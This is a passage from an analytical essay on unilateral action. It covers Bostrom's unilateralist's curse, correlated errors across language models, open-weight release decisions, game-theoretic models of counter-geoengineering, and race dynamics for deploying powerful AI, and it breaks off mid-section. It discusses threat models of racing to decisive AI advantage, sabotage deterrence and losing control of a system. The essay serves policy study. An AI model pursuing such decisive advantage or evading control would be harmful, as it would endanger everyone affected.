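Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle does badly on past cases. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of its involvement in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do no good. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted the embarrassing implication that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped investigating whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

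A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes this concession further. It adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. Where there is a special danger, as with weapons technology, it says the harms are widely understood and opponents of an initiative should argue about those specific harms.

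One reply is that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, is a famous exception, since their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Some of the examples also fall outside the theory. As one commenter on the post observes, many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so it is doubtful that they and Ellsberg shared a goal. The result of an imaginary vote also depends on who votes, and Ellsberg might have won one that included the American public.

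The most useful reply here is about who would be harmed by a mistake. Schindler and Tubman risked mainly their own lives, and a hospital could have abandoned hand-washing if it had not worked. The essay on digital minds accepts that acting alone can be beneficial when the downside is small and easy to reverse, or when it falls on the actor and everyone shares the benefits. A free driver's intervention meets neither condition. The historical record therefore strongly supports letting people dissent, publish heresies and break unjust laws, but gives much weaker support for letting them do irreversible things to everybody.

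The 2013 version also considers why acting alone might have worked out well in the past, and the explanation affects what to do now. If humanity was just lucky, the principle is still right for the future. The luck need not have been extraordinary, because the many separate gambles on science may have amounted to one large gamble that happened to succeed. If the curse helped by offsetting excessive deference to authority, removing the curse could make things worse wherever that deference survives. Bostrom and colleagues think the deference has weakened in science, which now gives prizes for originality. The same may be true of AI companies, which compete to be first, but nobody seems to have measured it.

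Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials should catch any dangers. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas most people think are worthless. Even a cheap sunshade would probably lead to long negotiations in which countries shared their information, so a single city would be unlikely to go ahead against the rest of the world.

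Armstrong names three situations in which the protection may fail: small chances of extreme harm, weak regulation and new technologies. Society gets little practice with rare disasters. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them defended their work with the usual internal reviews and appeals to the value of knowledge, which were not designed for risks on that scale. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had little capacity to control pollution. Armstrong put future AI in all three categories, though not the AI of 2016. Some of that future AI now exists, so his defence of institutions is less reassuring than it was when he wrote it.

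### Actors who are not altruistic

The principle of conformity is meant for people who act for the common good, but AI developers also have investors, salaries and reputations to consider. Suppose each of the five actors expects a private gain from going ahead that it values at 0.5, half the harm to the world. Each will then act if its estimate of the value to the world is above −0.5. The chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 57.8 to 84.2 percent, and the chance that a majority vote goes wrong rises from 3.1 to 17.5 percent. As in Weitzman's model, better evidence will not stop an actor whose private gain outweighs its concern about the harm.

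Selfish actors may also be sincere. A company that would profit from a release will find it easy to believe that the release is good for the world, which raises its estimate of the benefits and makes it more likely to be the one that acts. Consulting people who do not share the profit can reduce this bias, but consulting companies with the same interest may reinforce it. The 2013 version gives another reason to be careful about who defers to whom. If the bosses of a criminal cartel learned to defer to one another's judgment, they would cooperate better and everyone else would be worse off. A rule that made AI developers defer only to one another could have the same drawback.

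### AI developers: more actors, similar judgments

None of the cases Bostrom and colleagues discuss involves AI, so applying their formula to developers is an inference. The formula takes the number of actors as an input, and that number depends on the decision. Only a few companies can release one of the strongest models, but far more people can decide what to do with a capability once it is in a model that anyone can download.

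Open-weight models lag closed ones by only months. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did as well on narrow hacking tasks as closed models released four and five months earlier. In its 2025 tests the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026 and an average of four months for general capability earlier in the year. It also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. At that price, thousands of security researchers could decide for themselves whether publishing such an attack would usefully embarrass the browser's makers or merely help criminals.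 If publishing were harmful and each of 1,000 independent researchers had only a 1-in-200 chance of misjudging the case, the formula gives a 99.3 percent chance that at least one would publish.

A developer that releases its weights thus also increases the number of actors in later decisions. Well-meaning developers can easily disagree about whether to release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this choice and finds that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar capability. Sophisticated attackers may steal a model or find a substitute, while the people defending ordinary computer systems wait. In the paper's baseline, which rests on assumed values, these attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. One year after an immediate release, the attackers' expected gain, compared with no release, would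 be 39 percent of the capability's full value, and the defenders' would be 50 percent. Petty criminals, who have few substitutes, would gain almost all of it. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and each is best under some plausible-looking set of numbers. Two honest developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from slightly different guesses, and the one whose guesses favoured release would determine the outcome.

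Developers may differ less than this suggests, because they increasingly consult AI models that make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

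Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, all of them would reject (1 − 0.25)²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants. The same formula gives the chance that nobody acts in the theory of the curse. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuitable by any standard, so shared mistakes do not explain the whole gap. Still, the experiment shows that the formula can be far off when judgments are not independent.

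Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is inevitable with this measure, since two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors. The models are also old by now.

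Suppose the errors of the five actors in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.77. Each would still go wrong 15.9 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one went ahead would fall from 57.8 to about 32 percent. Similar judgments make the curse milder because an optimistic outlier is less likely, but they also make voting and pooling less effective. A majority vote would go wrong about 14 percent of the time instead of 3.1 percent, which is hardly better than asking one actor, and pooling the estimates would do no better. Developers advised by similar models could therefore consult widely and sincerely agree, yet still all be wrong.

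It is unclear how much people adopt the models' mistakes. Spiro found no detectable effect of ChatGPT's release on forecasts at Metaculus, a prediction website, beyond what both people and models would have learned from events. But the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect, and the site's users forecast much better than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A developer's staff deciding on an unprecedented release have no similar forecasting record to rely on.

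The simple theory also assumes that an initiative is worth the same whoever carries it out. This may not hold for AI, because developers often believe that a powerful system would be safer in their own hands. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the worse a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the sooner it moves, provided that it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Two rivals can both sincerely hold this belief, though they cannot both be right. Asking them to be more cautious about the technology would then speed them up, unless they also became less confident that they were the safer developer.

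## Theory: what happens when others can counter the intervention

Weitzman's free driver gets the level of intervention it wants because nobody else can undo what it does. If others can counter the intervention, the free driver has to consider their reaction, though the result may be conflict instead of agreement. Researchers have analyzed this in some detail for solar geoengineering.

### Two ways to cancel a sunshade

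Parker distinguishes two kinds of counter-geoengineering. A neutralizing method would remove the cooling particles or make them inert. Aircraft might spread a base that reacts with the sulphate, or a substance that makes the particles clump together and fall out sooner. A countervailing method would leave the particles in place and add something that warms the Earth, such as a strong greenhouse gas. Neither method is ready for use. Parker expects neutralizing to be safer because it could undo exactly what the other state did, would leave less room for miscalculation and would probably look less hostile.

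Parker sets three conditions for a threat to use either kind to be believable. Countering the cooling must cost little compared with the damage the threatening state expects from it, though it may cost much more than the cooling itself. The side effects on health and the environment must be tolerable. The countering agent must not stay in the air longer than the particles it offsets. Sulphur hexafluoride, a greenhouse gas that lasts for over 3,000 years, fails this last condition so badly that Parker compares it to a doomsday device.

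According to de Bolle and Kolemen's *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024), Russia may already have a countervailing method, which is to let methane escape from its gas wells and pipelines. Russia stands to gain from milder winters and an ice-free Arctic. De Bolle and Kolemen consider a modest sunshade that starts with 35,000 tonnes of sulphur a year and increases by that amount each year. By their rough calculation, Russia could cancel nearly all of the sunshade's cooling at first, and about 90 percent after five years, by leaking an extra quarter of its gas output. It could start with almost no warning. But methane stays in the air for around 12 years, far longer than the particles, so this method does badly on Parker's last condition. If both sides later agreed to stop, the cooling would fade first and the leftover methane would make the world warm faster than it does now.

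Parker sees both benefits and risks in counter-geoengineering. The power to veto cooling could force a would-be free driver to negotiate, and perhaps to cut its emissions before other countries let it cool the planet. But a single country could also block cooling that nearly everybody else wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it. Because neither side would know how determined the other was, each might keep increasing its own dose in the hope that the other would back down. Both cooling and warming would build up slowly, though, so the two sides could negotiate for months or years before either had much effect on the climate.

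### Who has the last word

Parker's argument for deterrence uses a game in which state A decides whether to cool the planet, and state B then decides whether to cancel the cooling. Suppose both get 0 if nobody acts. If A cools the planet and B accepts it, A gets 1 and B gets −2. If B cancels the cooling, both get −1. Once A has cooled the planet, B does better to cancel. A can foresee this, so it doesn't cool the planet.

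Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019) pointed out in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* that the result depends on the order of moves. Suppose the two states choose at the same time, or B has to commit first, and both would get −2 if B warmed and A didn't cool. Whatever B does, A now does better by cooling. B knows this, so it warms, and both end up at −1. In this game, B's threat to warm prevents the cooling only if B moves last.

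### A tug-of-war over temperature

Heyen and colleagues built a richer model in which two countries choose how much to intervene. Country A wants to change the world's temperature by T_A degrees and country B by T_B, where A wants more cooling than B. Let gᵢ be the change that country i tries to bring about, negative for cooling and positive for warming. The temperature then changes by T = g_A + g_B, and country i's payoff is

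−(b/2)(Tᵢ − T)² − (c/2)gᵢ².

The first part is its loss from living at a temperature it does not want, and the second is the cost of its own intervention. Both grow with the square, so the first small step is almost free and each further step costs more. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- θ = b/c, the benefit-cost ratio, which is high if temperature matters a lot or intervening is cheap.
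- T̄, the average of the two preferred changes. It is negative because the world starts out too warm on average.
- Δ, the asymmetry, which is half the gap between the two preferred changes.

Without a treaty, each country moves the temperature a fraction θ/(θ + 1) of the way from the level the other country's action would produce to its own preferred level. The result depends on whether Δ exceeds the threshold −T̄/(2θ + 1).

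Below the threshold, both countries cool. A does more of the work, and B benefits without paying much, so this is a free-rider equilibrium. Above the threshold, A cools more than B wants. If B has no countermeasure, it does nothing, and A is a free driver that cools by θ/(θ + 1) times its preferred amount. If B can warm the planet, the result is a clash, with

g_A = θT̄/(2θ + 1) − θΔ and g_B = θT̄/(2θ + 1) + θΔ.

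Suppose θ = 2, c = 1, T̄ = −2 and Δ = 2.5. A then wants 4.5 degrees of cooling and B wants half a degree of warming, and Δ is far above the threshold of 0.4. Without a countermeasure, A cools by 3 degrees and stops there because more would cost too much. If B can respond, its best reply is 2.3 degrees of warming. A would then want to cool by 4.6 degrees, and B would respond with 3.4 degrees of warming. These replies converge when A cools by 5.8 degrees and B warms by 4.2. In the model, both countries foresee this and go straight to those levels.

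The countries can avoid the clash by signing one of two treaties. Under a moratorium, neither intervenes. Under a deployment treaty, they choose the amount of cooling that gives the best total payoff and each do half.

| Outcome | What A does | What B does | Temperature change | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driver | Cools by 3 | Nothing | −3.0 | −6.75 | −12.25 | −19.0 |
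| Clash | Cools by 5.8 | Warms by 4.2 | −1.6 | −25.23 | −13.23 | −38.5 |
| Moratorium | Nothing | Nothing | 0 | −20.25 | −0.25 | −20.5 |
| Deployment treaty | Cools by 0.9 | Cools by 0.9 | −1.8 | −7.81 | −5.58 | −13.4 |

The clash and the deployment treaty lead to almost the same temperature, but the countries spend 25.6 on the clash and only 0.8 under the treaty. B ends up slightly worse off in the clash than if it had tolerated the free driver, and it is worse off whenever θ is above about 1.62. B still cannot convincingly promise to stay out, because once A has cooled by 3 degrees, a little warming costs B almost nothing and brings the temperature closer to what B wants.

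### Why the countermeasure leads to a moratorium

Without a countermeasure, A has no reason to sign either treaty, because it gets −6.75 by acting alone, −7.81 under the deployment treaty and −20.25 under a moratorium. B would sign either one, but it has nothing to threaten A with.

With the countermeasure, A's payoff without a treaty falls from −6.75 to −25.23, the payoff from the clash. Both countries now prefer either treaty to no treaty, which makes both treaties stable as Heyen and colleagues define the term. But A prefers the deployment treaty and B prefers the moratorium. The model breaks such ties in favour of the moratorium, on the grounds that doing nothing is the status quo and that people may judge a harmful action more severely than a harmful omission.

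The total payoff is then −20.5, slightly worse than the −19.0 under the free driver, but each country's payoff changes much more. B gains 12, while A loses 13.5 because it has to live with all the warming it wanted to prevent.

The countermeasure's effect depends on how much the countries disagree. The following ranges come from the paper's formulas, with the example's other numbers unchanged.

| Asymmetry Δ | Without a countermeasure | With a countermeasure | Effect on the total payoff |
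|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Free riding, or a treaty if the countries are nearly identical | The same | None |
| 0.4 to 0.96 | Free driver | Clash | Worse |
| 0.96 to 1.0 | Free driver | Deployment treaty | Better |
| 1.0 to 1.79 | Deployment treaty | Deployment treaty | None |
| 1.79 to 2.0 | Deployment treaty | Moratorium | Worse |
| 2.0 to 2.8 | Free driver | Moratorium | Worse |
| Above 2.8 | Free driver | Moratorium | Better |

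The clash occurs when the disagreement is modest because B then wants only a little less cooling than A provides. B can correct the temperature cheaply, whereas a treaty would make it pay half the cost of the cooling. When the countries disagree more, a clash becomes so expensive that both prefer to sign some kind of agreement.

The worked example is close to the paper's own calibration, in which θ is about 2.15 and T̄ is −2.1°C. Heyen and colleagues based these figures on estimates of how temperature affects economic growth and what a sulphur programme would cost, assuming countries with economies as large as that of the United States. They left Δ open because nobody has a good measure of how far countries' wishes differ. They imagine two countries whose average temperatures were 16°C and 10°C before industrialisation, and which have both warmed by 3°C. If both consider 13°C ideal, Δ is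 3. If each prefers a temperature halfway between its old one and 13°C, Δ is 1.5. By the paper's formulas, the countermeasure would make no difference at 1.5, do harm between about 1.8 and 2.9, and help slightly at 3, so the calibration doesn't settle whether the countermeasure is a good thing.

### Assumptions that could reverse the result

This result depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. If A and B chose the deployment treaty whenever both treaties were stable, the countermeasure in the example would raise the total from −19.0 to −13.4 instead of lowering it to −20.5. Heyen and colleagues say they would view counter-geoengineering much more favorably if they were sure countries would choose this way.

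Payments between the countries would also change the result. Heyen and colleagues leave them out because governments often find them politically unacceptable. In the example without a countermeasure, A loses 1.06 by joining the deployment treaty and B gains 6.67, so B could pay A to join. With a countermeasure, the likely alternative to the deployment treaty is a moratorium. Compared with the moratorium, B loses 5.33 under the deployment treaty and A gains 12.44, so A would pay B. If payments were possible, the countries could agree on the deployment treaty with or without the countermeasure, and the countermeasure would only change who pays.

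Bakalova and Belaia (2023), in *Stability of Efficient International Agreements on Solar Geoengineering*, reached a similar conclusion for larger groups with no countermeasure. In their model, countries that want less cooling can afford to compensate all the would-be free drivers through a common fund. They assume that each would-be free driver expects the others to keep cooperating if it leaves. They also assume that the contributors raise enough money, because the agreement collapses if they don't. They found that an agreement can survive without payments if deployment is expensive and countermeasures are available.

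A moderately expensive countermeasure does more good than a cheap one. Suppose each amount of warming costs B five times as much as the same amount of cooling costs A. In a clash, A would cool by 3.8 degrees, B would warm by 1.2, and A's payoff would be about −11. A would prefer the deployment treaty to this outcome but would still reject a moratorium. The deployment treaty is then the only one that both will sign, and the total is −13.4. If the countermeasure costs more than about twenty times as much as cooling, however, A would rather fight. Heyen and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. The deployment treaty has the best prospects when countering is somewhat more expensive than cooling, the moratorium does best when it is somewhat cheaper, and a clash becomes more likely at both extremes.

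In a seven-country version of the model, one country wanted strong cooling and the other six all wanted the same moderate amount. The countermeasure again turned free driving into a clash and made the free driver willing to accept a moratorium. A deployment treaty among all seven remained unattractive to the free driver, because its wishes would count for only a seventh of the total. Treaties between the free driver and some of the others became stable over a much wider range. With five or more countries, a clash can even be better for the group than free driving, because so many countries benefit when somebody limits the cooling.

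All these versions assume that countries disagree only about temperature. CCCEP's *Engineering the planet's temperature* (2019), the researchers' summary for a British climate policy centre, acknowledges that countries may also care about rainfall, and that the particles could cause acid rain or damage the ozone layer. Adding warming agents would not undo these side effects and might cause others, so a real clash could be worse than the modelled one.

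### Whether the parties would keep an agreement

Heyen and colleagues assume that countries which sign a treaty will obey it. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2022) considers an agreement that nobody enforces. Two blocs repeatedly face the same decision, and if either breaks the agreement, they fight in every later round. Both blocs care about the temperature, but they also dislike geoengineering itself, whoever does it. A parameter z measures how risky they think it is.

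In Lehmann's example, one bloc wants 2 degrees of cooling, the other wants 1 degree of warming, and z is 1. Without an agreement, the first cools by 1.67 degrees and the second warms by 1.33, so the temperature falls by 0.33. Under the most stable agreement, they reach the same temperature with a ninth of the effort. A bloc that breaks the agreement gains for one round and loses in every later one. By Lehmann's formula, both will keep it if they care about the next round at least a fifth as much as about the present one.

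If z is 4 instead, that requirement rises from 20 to about 29 percent. Fear of the technology therefore makes the agreement slightly less stable, because blocs that are more afraid of geoengineering would fight with less of it, making the punishment for breaking the agreement milder. This result assumes that both sides are equally afraid and that each notices at once when the other cheats. Bas and Mahajan (2020), whose model Lehmann simplified, found in *Contesting the Climate* that cooperation becomes less attractive if interventions are hard to monitor or to trace to a culprit.

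A sunshade should be fairly easy to monitor. According to SRM360's *SRM & Security* (2026), a briefing written with the Center for Climate and Security, other countries would notice the new aircraft and unusual airbases well before deployment. Satellites would then detect the millions of tonnes of sulphate. The briefing compares this with a country enriching uranium for a bomb, which takes years and gives others time to interrupt it.

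### Which AI interventions can others counter?

Applying these models to AI is again an inference. They fit best when an intervention needs constant renewal, everyone shares its effects, and opponents can offset those effects to varying degrees. Few AI interventions have all these features.

| AI intervention | What others can do beforehand | What anyone can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A service running on its owner's computers | Forbid it or refuse to connect to it | The owner or its government can shut it down, and other countries can block access |
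| AI agents acting on other people's computers | Repair and protect those computers | Remove the agents and restore the systems, but not make stolen data secret again |
| Published model weights | Persuade, forbid or prevent the holder from publishing | Protect likely targets, but not recall the copies |
| A published method, such as a mathematical attack | Replace the affected systems, if the discoverer gives warning | Stop using those systems, but not make people forget the method |
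| AI far beyond human ability | Block its construction or use | Perhaps nothing |

A service that runs on a company's own computers is the closest to a sunshade, because its direct effects stop when the company stops running it. But only the company and governments with authority over it or its data centres can shut the service down. Other governments can usually only block access for their own citizens, which does not protect them from what people elsewhere do with the service. The countries that object most strongly may therefore have no veto.

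Patching, or repairing a flaw in software, is a neutralizing countermeasure. Suppose somebody publishes a way to break into a common program. Each owner who installs the patch cancels the effect on their own computers without changing anyone else's. Unlike A and B, the publisher and the owners are not fighting over a single shared level, and a patch does not harm the publisher. A clash is unlikely unless the publisher keeps looking for new flaws. However, patching does little to deter someone who mainly wants fame or wants to hurt whoever is slow to patch. The burden is also very uneven, because the publisher acts once while thousands of organisations have to respond.

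Countervailing would mean adding a second intervention to offset the first. For example, a developer might respond to a dangerous open-weight model by releasing the weights of an equally capable one designed to help defenders. As in the methane case, the countermeasure could do harm of its own, because attackers could adapt the second model and nobody could withdraw it if the danger from the first one passed. Similarly, two governments that used AI to flood the same public with opposing propaganda might cancel out each other's influence on opinion but still leave people less able to trust what they read.

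Other actors cannot undo the publication of model weights or methods. In Parker's game, if B cannot cancel what A has done, A acts, gets 1 and leaves B with −2. There may also be no time to negotiate, since uploading a file takes minutes, whereas a sunshade takes years to prepare. Outsiders can observe the large data centres needed to train a leading model, but not a decision to release a model that already exists. Lehmann's form of punishment doesn't fit a single irreversible release, because the release cannot be withdrawn in a later round. A developer that expects to release more models, or a company that needs customers or a licence, still has something to lose, but someone who leaks a stolen model anonymously has much less.

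Sometimes defenders can act first. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their cryptographic methods, which gives users time to replace the affected systems, so the methods will do less damage if they become public later. But a new cipher cannot protect messages that someone has already copied in encrypted form and may later be able to decrypt.

### Cancelling the effect or attacking the source

If others cannot cancel an intervention afterwards, they may try to stop the actor from carrying it out. Parker sharply distinguishes neutralizing the particles, which counts as counter-geoengineering, from shooting down the aircraft, which is military action and could start a war between great powers. Bas and Mahajan include both options in their model and find that countries may prefer force under certain conditions.

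An extension of the worked example, which is not in either paper, can show when this might happen. Suppose B cannot warm the planet but can stop A's programme before it starts. Let K be B's loss from doing so, including the risk of retaliation. B gets −0.25 − K if it blocks A and −12.25 if it doesn't, so its threat to block A is believable if K is below 12. A would get −20.25 if B blocked it and −7.81 if it signed the deployment treaty, so it would much rather sign.

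B would get −5.58 under that treaty, which is better than blocking A only if K is above 5.33. If K is lower, B will block A and refuse to share control. If K is between 5.33 and 12, both countries prefer the treaty, and above 12 A can ignore the threat. As with countermeasures, the agreement is better when carrying out the threat would hurt B moderately than when it would hurt B only a little. But this assumes that A and B agree about K. If A thinks K is 15 and B thinks it is 10, A will start its programme and B will attack it. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on a threat of this kind.

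An attack on the source is also harder to adjust than a countermeasure. In the model, B can offset as much of the cooling as it likes, and either side can cut back its effort if talks go well. Destroying a data centre is much closer to all or nothing, and the centre may also run services that hospitals or banks depend on. The attack may also fail to stop the intervention, because the owner may have copied the model elsewhere. Once the weights are public, attacking the developer achieves nothing. If the danger is a method, the source is everyone who knows it, which may include researchers in several countries.

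The timing of these threats also complicates agreements about AI. Opponents who can only block an intervention have to act while they are still unsure what the developer intends, and a developer that fears sabotage has reason to hide its work, which makes a moratorium harder to verify. If weights were publicly released in violation of a ban, everyone could see it, but it would be too late to reverse the release. To prevent it, the parties would have to monitor who holds the strongest models and how well the holders protect them, which is much more intrusive than watching for unusual aircraft.

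## Theory: models of deploying powerful AI first or waiting

If nobody can undo a deployment, a state or company that fears a rival's AI may decide to deploy its own first. Several recent papers model this choice by adding a prize for being first and a chance of ruin for everyone to the free-driver model.

### How the size of the disaster drops out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers two players who can each deploy an AI system that would be worth V to its owner. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π. If it goes wrong, both players suffer a loss of D, whoever deployed. If it goes well, the player who came second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

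- (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for deploying first, and
- SπV − (1 − π)D for coming second.

Each player tries to be first if the first payoff is larger. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the condition becomes V > I/((1 − 2S)π), or V > I/π if the second player gets nothing.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used in reply. A state that doesn't strike is assumed to survive, so waiting is worth 0, and striking pays only if V exceeds

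V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 100, the nuclear threshold is 102 and the AI threshold is 2. If D rises to 1,000, the nuclear threshold becomes 1,002 and the AI threshold is still 2.

For prizes between 2 and 102, a player expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse. Someone deciding for both players would count D twice and wait until the prize reached 202.

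The threshold of 2 depends on the loser getting nothing, which Tan assumes of a race to AI that matches people at all mental work. Sharing the prize raises the threshold, but slowly at first. It is 4 if the second player gets a quarter of the prize, 10 at 40 percent and 100 at 49 percent. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys unsafely also raises the threshold, because it doesn't cancel out. The penalty would have to be 2D, or 200, to raise the threshold to 202, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much money in advance.

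### What waiting changes

In the nuclear formula, a state that waits is safe because its enemy waits too, while in the AI formula, a player who waits faces the same danger because the rival goes ahead. Tan defends the AI assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, but this difference in assumptions produces much of the contrast between the two cases.

To see how much, let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits, and πᵣ the chance that the rival's system is safe. If the loser gets nothing, the threshold becomes

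V = (I + [(1 − π) − q(1 − πᵣ)]D)/π.

The part in square brackets is how much the player's own deployment adds to the chance of disaster. Tan's paper allows the two systems to differ in safety, but it does not include q, which is added here.

| What the player expects if it waits | Prize needed to justify deploying |
|---|---|
| The rival deploys a system that is 49% likely to be safe | 0 |
| The rival deploys a system that is 50% likely to be safe | 2 |
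| The same, but with a 10% chance that the rival holds back | 12 |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that the rival holds back | 52 |
| The rival deploys a system that is 75% likely to be safe | 52 |
| The rival deploys a perfectly safe system, or certainly holds back | 102 |

A small chance that the rival will hold back strongly affects whether a player should deploy, as does a small difference in safety between their systems. A player who thinks its own system is just one percentage point safer than the rival's should deploy even if there is no prize for doing so.

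Waiting could also slow the rival. In Tan's formula for safety research, if one period of work cuts the chance of failure to a half, a second period of the same length cuts it to a quarter. A rival that took twice as long because nobody was chasing it would therefore raise the threshold from 2 to 52. But the rival may be worse at safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower six months behind, assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast. Such a rival would need twice as long as the leader just to cut its chance of failure to a half.

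How close q is to 1 is an empirical question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If this is right, an American effort to get there first could push China into racing.

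### The Manhattan trap

Advocates of such a sprint usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Security good enough to stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the research would give it more reason to attack. A system that could overwhelm every other military would also probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of a successful project would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so they could stage a coup even if the project was meant to protect democracy from China.

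Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11 percent likely to do the same, so they think imperfect verification could be enough.

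The numbers are invented, though, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the payoff for racing alone were 9, the state would need to be 50 percent confident. If it were more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

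The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that both sides could refrain from building, an outcome worth 0 to each. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be. A commenter objects that leaders may value winning more than the post supposes, since a powerful AI might save them from dying of old age. If winning is as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

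This is the same condition as the upper edge of the suicide region, except for the cost I. So Tan's players are in a trust dilemma. Each deploys at a loss because it is sure the other will, and both would be better off if neither did. The next table is not from any of these papers. It uses the earlier numbers and assumes that if both players deploy at once, each has an even chance of the prize.

| Prize V | Neither deploys | Deploying alone | Rival deploys alone | Both deploy | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to wait |
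|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −46 | −50 | −48.5 | 3% |
| 50 | 0 | −26 | −50 | −38.5 | 31% |
| 90 | 0 | −6 | −50 | −28.5 | 78% |
| 110 | 0 | 4 | −50 | −23.5 | No amount is enough |

A bigger prize for being first is therefore harmful well before it makes deployment worthwhile in itself, because the players need more trust to wait. They need less trust when the disaster would be bigger. If D doubles to 200, the confidence needed to wait at a prize of 50 falls from 31 to 13 percent. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs in some other way. That follows if each player is certain the other will deploy, but if they only suspect it, an accident that made both more afraid could be enough to stop them.

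### How much the prize tempts

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, separates the value of winning from how much speed helps a country win. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, but if either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the extra danger. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is less than a half.

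If the other country accelerates, c is lost whichever pace this country chooses, so it cancels, as D does in Tan's model, and accelerating is best. If the other country keeps to the normal pace, accelerating gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if c is larger. With A − B = 10 and x = 0.2, for example, the gain is 3. Halving A − B would halve the gain, and so would raising x to 0.35, because speed would then have less effect on who wins.

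Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn payoffs in each round before the winning AI arrives. Suppose c is 1, so that accelerating has a net gain of 2 when that AI arrives, and each country keeps to one pace until then. If there is a 90 percent chance that the AI won't arrive in a given round, restraint is stable as long as the normal pace earns at least 0.22 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is only 50 percent, the difference must be at least 2. An agreement that was stable when the AI was unlikely to arrive soon could therefore break down as its arrival became more likely.

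These countries can only speed up or hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also lets the United States and China sabotage each other. It finds that both do, though a growing risk of catastrophe could create conditions for cooperation.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a more hopeful model. Two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. The outcome depends on five quantities:

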